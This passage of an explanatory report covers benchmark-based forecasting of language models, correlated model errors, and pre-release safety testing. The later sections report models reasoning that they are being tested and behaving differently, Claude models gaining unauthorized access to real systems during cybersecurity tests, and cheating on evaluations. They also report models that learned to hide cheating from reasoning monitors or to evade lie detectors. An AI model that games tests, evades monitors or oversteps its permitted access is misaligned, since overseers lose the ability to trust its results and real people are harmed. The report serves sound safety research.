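Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, networks first trained on a large general set of pictures followed a different line from networks without that training. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, the models hardly followed a line. Those that detected tumours with 95% accuracy on familiar slides ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the unfamiliar ones.

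### When better models do worse

The line can slope downwards if models rely on a cue that helps with familiar data but misleads with new data. Suppose most waterbirds in the training pictures appear in front of water. A classifier can then gain accuracy by relying on the background, but the more it does this, the worse it will do on pictures with swapped backgrounds. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found downward slopes in the tissue slides and in four of five other datasets.

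They think earlier studies missed these slopes because of which models those studies compared. To test this, they retrained the last layer of ten networks trained on the tissue slides, for one to ten rounds. Among versions of the same network, accuracy on the new hospital's slides usually fell as accuracy on familiar slides rose. When they compared only the ten-round versions across all ten networks, the pattern disappeared. Cox and colleagues' constraint on climate sensitivity also depended on which models they included.

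Models that are more accurate on familiar data can also be more accurate on a new test set as a whole, yet less accurate on most of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to recognize whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on X-rays from a different source. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar X-rays and accuracy on the new ones was 0.86. The researchers then searched for a group of the new X-rays with the lowest possible correlation, and found one, containing 77% of the new X-rays, where it was −0.60.

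A hypothetical pair of models shows how this can happen. On a quarter of the X-rays, model A gets 50% right and model B gets 90%. On the other three-quarters, A gets 75% right and B gets 73%. B is more accurate overall, by 77% to 69%, but less accurate on that larger group.

Caldwell and colleagues objected that a large enough search of climate data will find some correlation by chance, and the same objection applies to deliberately searching for a negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues answered it by checking their result on models they had left out of the search, including some with quite different designs. The correlation stayed positive for random groups of X-rays and was near zero for the X-rays that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlation. But the check used new models on the same X-rays, so the negative correlation might be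 weaker on a new set of X-rays.

The size of the problem also varies. In one collection of photographs and drawings, the reversal affected only about 6% of the pictures. Vision-language models, which learn from both images and text, showed no reversal on the selected X-rays, with a correlation of 0.94. The researchers don't take this as proof of robustness, because the models may have seen the X-rays in training, or both sets may have been equally unlike their training data.

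Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that upward lines are so common because most test sets change the data without changing the misleading cues. They work out the conditions under which a change would expose a model's reliance on such cues, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. They suggest looking for better tests in natural upheavals, such as a pandemic. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, add that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

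The regression itself doesn't show which cues the models use, so it can't warn an evaluator that the line will fail on new data.

### Placing language models on a few dimensions

Language models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this pattern to forecast performance on harder tasks. They collected the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families (a family is a set of models that a developer built in the same way but in different sizes) and looked for the combinations of scores that accounted for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasized maths and code and a third that emphasized programming brought the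 total to about 97%.

They treated these three combinations as capabilities and proposed two relationships:

capability ≈ family's starting level + family's efficiency × log(training compute)

logit(score on new task) ≈ α + β₁ × capability 1 + β₂ × capability 2 + β₃ × capability 3

Like the probit, the logit stretches the ends of the scale. The second formula doesn't contain training compute, so researchers can apply it to models whose developers keep that figure secret.

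Ruan's group fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the performance of 30 stronger ones. It worked well even on tasks such as unscrambling words, where small models do little better than chance and larger ones seem to improve suddenly. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, though GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the only models in that test. The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts were still accurate when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Few emergent constraints have been tested with the formula fixed in advance, though four months is a short time between generations of models.

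#### Forecasts for the models of 2025 and 2026

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested a related method on more recent models. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23% of the possible scores were available. Two numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores on shared benchmarks. For each of 27 newly released models, they fitted the method to data from before the model's release, then used five of its scores to predict the rest. The median error was 4.83 percentage points.

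That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but it may not be enough to tell two leading models apart, and half of the errors were larger. Some of the error comes from the testing rather than the prediction method, because changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also caution that a benchmark with predictable scores can still be worth running, since it may show where a model fails.

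A more serious limitation is that the method can predict only what benchmark scores reflect. For example, it would not have predicted the extra errors made by the language models that researchers trained to sound warmer.

Relationships can also shift as developers find better methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best performance that models reach with a given amount of training compute. This limit was stable over time for most tasks, but it kept moving for mathematical reasoning. A line fitted to older models' maths performance would therefore have become outdated, much as constraints based on subtropical clouds did when climate models began to differ over the Southern Ocean.

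### How often language models make the same mistake

A trend across 80 models is stronger evidence than a trend across ten, but only if the models differ enough from one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

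| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. That agreement still matters to anyone who combines models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

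Three other papers estimated how many independent models a group of models is equivalent to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to judge how one sentence relates to another. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates.

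| Study | Group | Correlation between errors | Independent equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 models | 0.67 within families, 0.53 between them | 2.9 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |

The second row uses a different formula from the other two, so the comparison is rough. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the equivalent number of independent judges above about 2.6.

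The average correlation can still understate how often every model fails at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. All three could then fail together on a quarter of the questions, or never. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the rate implied by the correlations between pairs. That is only 17 problems, but no system that picks one of the models' answers could have solved them.

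#### Common ancestry, common data and distillation

Common ancestry explains part of the overlap in errors. Kim and colleagues found that, among the Hugging Face models, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7. On HELM, the company effect was only 2 points. Chen likewise found error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of tasks. Using models from different companies therefore removes only a little of the shared error.

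More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Training on similar text could cause this. So could errors in the answer key, because two models that both give the correct answer would then be marked as making the same mistake. As models improve, these cases make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, probably reduces independence too, since the new model can pick up the old one's mistakes along with its skills. Researchers can't easily correct for this because developers don't always disclose distillation. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related. Distillation could explain the match, but so could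 a shared base model.

Both kinds of dependence affect forecasts. Related models make a fitted line look more certain than it is. If deviations from the line had a correlation of 0.5 within each of Ruan's 21 families and none between them, the 77 models would provide as much information as about 33 independent ones. As with climate models, a weakness that all the models share would not show up in the scatter around the line.

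### Applying the climate checklist

The dispute over emergent constraints suggests checking whether any such forecast has a stated mechanism, whether the relationship held in later models, and whether the researchers accounted for both the number of relationships they tried and the errors the models share.

| Study | Mechanism | Later models | Search | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | A tentative theory, based on simplified data | Other groups found reversals | One main predictor | Many designs, but the same training data |
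| Ruan and colleagues | Compute raises a few general capabilities | Held for 20 models over four months | Formulas published in advance | Regression treats models as independent |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Two statistical factors | Median error of 4.83 points on 27 models | Compared 84 versions of the method | Removed near-duplicate models |
| Salaudeen and colleagues, on X-rays | Reliance on misleading cues | Held for other designs, but not for vision-language models | Checked on models left out of the search | Repeated with separate model families |

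None of them fully meets all four conditions. Of the forecasting studies, Ruan's comes closest because the group committed itself before the new models existed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested more recent models, but they compared versions of their method on scores collected up to May 2026, so their choice of version may already have benefited from results for some of the "new" models.

The weakest part of this approach is its account of mechanism. "General capability" is a weighted average of scores, and naming it doesn't explain why it should predict performance on a new task. One coding benchmark may predict another because both require many of the same skills, much as snowmelt in spring predicts snowmelt in a warmer century. There is no comparable reason to expect a maths score to predict whether a model will deceive its users. Banerjee and colleagues, who rank image classifiers by their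 circuits, do at least propose a mechanism.

These forecasts are most reliable for filling in a missing benchmark score, where a mistake does little harm because someone can run the benchmark. People need them more for rare and dangerous behaviour, which is hard to provoke in a test, but researchers have few past measurements of it to fit a line to.

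## What release testing adds, and models that notice a test

Before releasing a model, developers try to provoke dangerous behaviour in it. They publish the results in system cards, and some also publish risk reports, which argue that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's recent system cards include measurements of activations, so they give some idea of how much internal evidence matters in a company's decision whether to release a model.

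### Internal evidence and Anthropic's verdicts

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 300 pages long, mostly about the model's behaviour and abilities. But the researchers also searched the model's activations for things it represented but didn't write down. "Awareness" in the table means only that the network represents something, not that it is conscious.

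| What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Awareness that an action crosses a line | Present while the model took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal |
| Awareness of being tested or graded | Significant, and not always put into words |
| Change in awareness of grading during training | It increased, and it differed between sets of coding tasks |
| Awareness of grading in ordinary use | Lower than in training |
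| Effect of suppressing awareness of grading | The model communicated differently in coding tasks |

The first finding is useful because behaviour alone can't show whether a model knows it is breaking a rule. Clearer instructions might be enough if it doesn't know, but probably not if it does. Despite the finding, Anthropic released the model and judged that there was a low risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

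In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because models had misbehaved in a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. In April, it had called the risk from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, very low but higher than for previous models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had described the risk from Fable 5 as "very low", although the June card had said "low".

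Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's argument as eight claims. One is that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to be adversarial, the details of how it trained these models, and its tests of them. Internal measurements contribute mainly to the tests. Other claims concern what would happen if the tests had missed something, and depend on monitoring and containment.

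OpenAI seems to rely on behaviour even more. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists four kinds of check that OpenAI uses: fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring during internal use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. None of these necessarily involves reading a model's activations.

It is also unclear what internal measurement would be bad enough to stop a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Anthropic's November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is low, but calls the company's marginal judgements "a function of vibes". The second version of ClimateBench, by contrast, states the pass marks for its physical entry checks in advance. Anthropic's researchers may have good reasons for their judgement, but an outsider can't tell how much the internal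 measurements affected it.

### How often models suspect a test

A climate model cannot react to being evaluated. Modellers may tune it to do well on a test, but the finished model makes the same calculation whether a scientist is checking it or a city is using it to plan flood defences. A language model's behaviour depends on everything in its input, and a test can contain clues that it is a test, such as simulated tools whose responses are inconsistent with each other. The model can therefore behave differently in a test than in use, even if nobody intended it to.

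Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". The simplest of several ways to measure it is to count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model did this significantly more often than earlier models. The highest figure comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. It reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

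Counting such remarks is a crude way to measure whether a model notices a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more of them than Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. The model's activations suggested that it had privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

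For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter definition. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made.

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
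| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap. Even if a model suspected a test in every run, it would be safe to judge by its test results as long as it always behaved the same way. It would not be safe to do so if the model behaved much better when it suspected a test, even if it rarely did.

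### What suspicion does to a test result

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs but only 5% of ordinary conversations, the two rates of misbehaviour are:

rate in tests = 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

rate in use = 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

The model would misbehave more than three times as often in use as in the tests, though these numbers are only an illustration.

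Testers could try to correct for this by looking only at runs in which the model showed no suspicion. But if it shows suspicion 96% of the time, only about four runs out of 100 remain. Even if the model behaved well in all four, its true rate of misbehaviour when it isn't suspicious could be as high as 53% (at the usual 95% confidence level). The four runs might also be unusual, for instance because they involved milder temptations.

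Testers can also make the tests more realistic. AISI built an environment that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than in Petri, a standard testing tool from Anthropic. AISI also checked whether models could distinguish its simulated sessions from records of real coding work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used simulated work at an AI company to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. Realism evidently has limits, though, since the 96% figure also comes from AISI.

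The third option requires access to the model's internals. Researchers find the pattern of activity that represents being tested, suppress it and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. With Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention increased deception more than it had in earlier models. This method is the best argument for looking inside models before release, because it estimates the effect Cheema wants to know about. The result isn't conclusive, since steering can have side effects and the suppressed pattern may have other functions in the network. Researchers would need to show that suppressing unrelated patterns of similar strength doesn't make the model behave equally badly.

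### When the people were real

Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

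A similar incident happened at AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly.

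The belief that the targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that nothing is real. They found similar results in models from other companies. A model that suspects a test may act more carefully in an ordinary safety test but use that suspicion to justify harmful actions in a hacking exercise, so tests can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

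Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or recognized the evaluation. The same doubt can apply to any improvement. Suppose one model opens forbidden files in 30% of test scenarios and its successor in only 5%, but the successor also suspects a test more often. Repeating the scenarios with the successor's awareness of the test suppressed would help separate the two explanations.

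### Behaviour that appeared only in use

In mid-2026 OpenAI reported that, during internal use, a new model had behaved in ways that had not appeared in tests before deployment. Some of its actions looked harmless individually but together suggested misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's researchers concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

Evaluation awareness could produce such a gap, but so could the length of the tasks. A model that works for hours meets obstacles that don't arise in a short test. If task length is the explanation, looking inside the model during the short test might not have helped, because whatever led to the behaviour may not have been active yet. Similarly, CESM2's faulty limit on ice crystals did little harm to its simulation of the twentieth century but made its simulated ice age far too cold. Climate scientists could find that limit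 by reading the code, whereas AI researchers usually have to see a mechanism operating before they can identify it.

Tests can also mislead people about what a model can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may appear to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the task.

### Training a model to pass an internal test

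A bad reading on an internal measurement is informative if developers use the measurement only as a check. If they train the model until the reading improves, the model may learn to produce good readings without becoming any safer. Tuning a climate model to past warming has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on this danger, often called "Goodharting" after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that measures tend to become unreliable once people treat them as targets.

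The best-known experiment on this danger used a model's written reasoning rather than its activations. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, and penalized it whenever a second model detected an intention to cheat in its reasoning. A little of this training helped, but with too much, the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

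Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector that reads a model's activations to help decide which answers to reward. In some conditions the model learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. But when the detector caught enough of the lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original version, the same method produced honest models. Training on a fixed collection of answers, which gave the model less chance to discover ways around the detector, kept deception below 25% with realistically accurate detectors.

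So training against an internal measure doesn't always make it unreliable. The outcome depends on how accurate the measure is and how much freedom the model has to find a way around it. But the experiments were much simpler than the training of a commercial model. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts AISI interviewed were divided on whether a model trained to cooperate with oversight would still do so once deployed.

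Developers already put some pressure on written reasoning. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading "quite a lot". Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, though grading may not be the cause. AISI reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than it expected. As written reasoning becomes less useful, developers will have more reason to rely on activations and more temptation to train on them.

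Developers could spoil an internal measure even without training on it. If a company makes several versions of a model and releases the one with the best reading, that reading will probably be too optimistic, for the same reason that the best of 27 private leaderboard scores is. Keeping some measures out of both training and selection would help. But a developer that uses one of these measures to find a problem will want to fix the problem, and the fix makes the measure less independent.

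### Who can look inside

Climate scientists can download CMIP's output, including intermediate quantities such as clouds and radiation, so they can run many process diagnostics without access to the models. Nothing comparable exists for Anthropic's or OpenAI's leading models. Outsiders can study the activations of models with public weights, such as Llama, but they mostly have to accept the developer's measurements for the models in these system cards.

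Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, wants to place evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have usually received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, though some of the worst risks arise while a company is using earlier versions internally. It adds that safety depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model. Apollo is trying to become such an evaluator, so it stands to benefit from the proposal, but OpenAI's experience supports the point about internal use.

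Anthropic has begun to share some material. It assembled transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and found a set that its own search had missed, including one of the four incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no other case of similar severity. Using one model to check another is probably unavoidable at that scale, but it makes independent access more valuable. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems used to evaluate them, which could let a misaligned model sabotage its own tests.

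Developers have better reasons for secrecy than climate modellers, because anyone who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards. But they could publish activations from a standard set of test conversations without releasing the weights, much as CMIP publishes output without requiring anyone to hand over a working model. Other researchers could then check claims such as the 43% figure. Measuring the effect of evaluation awareness would still require access to the model, because researchers would need to suppress a pattern of activations and rerun the test.
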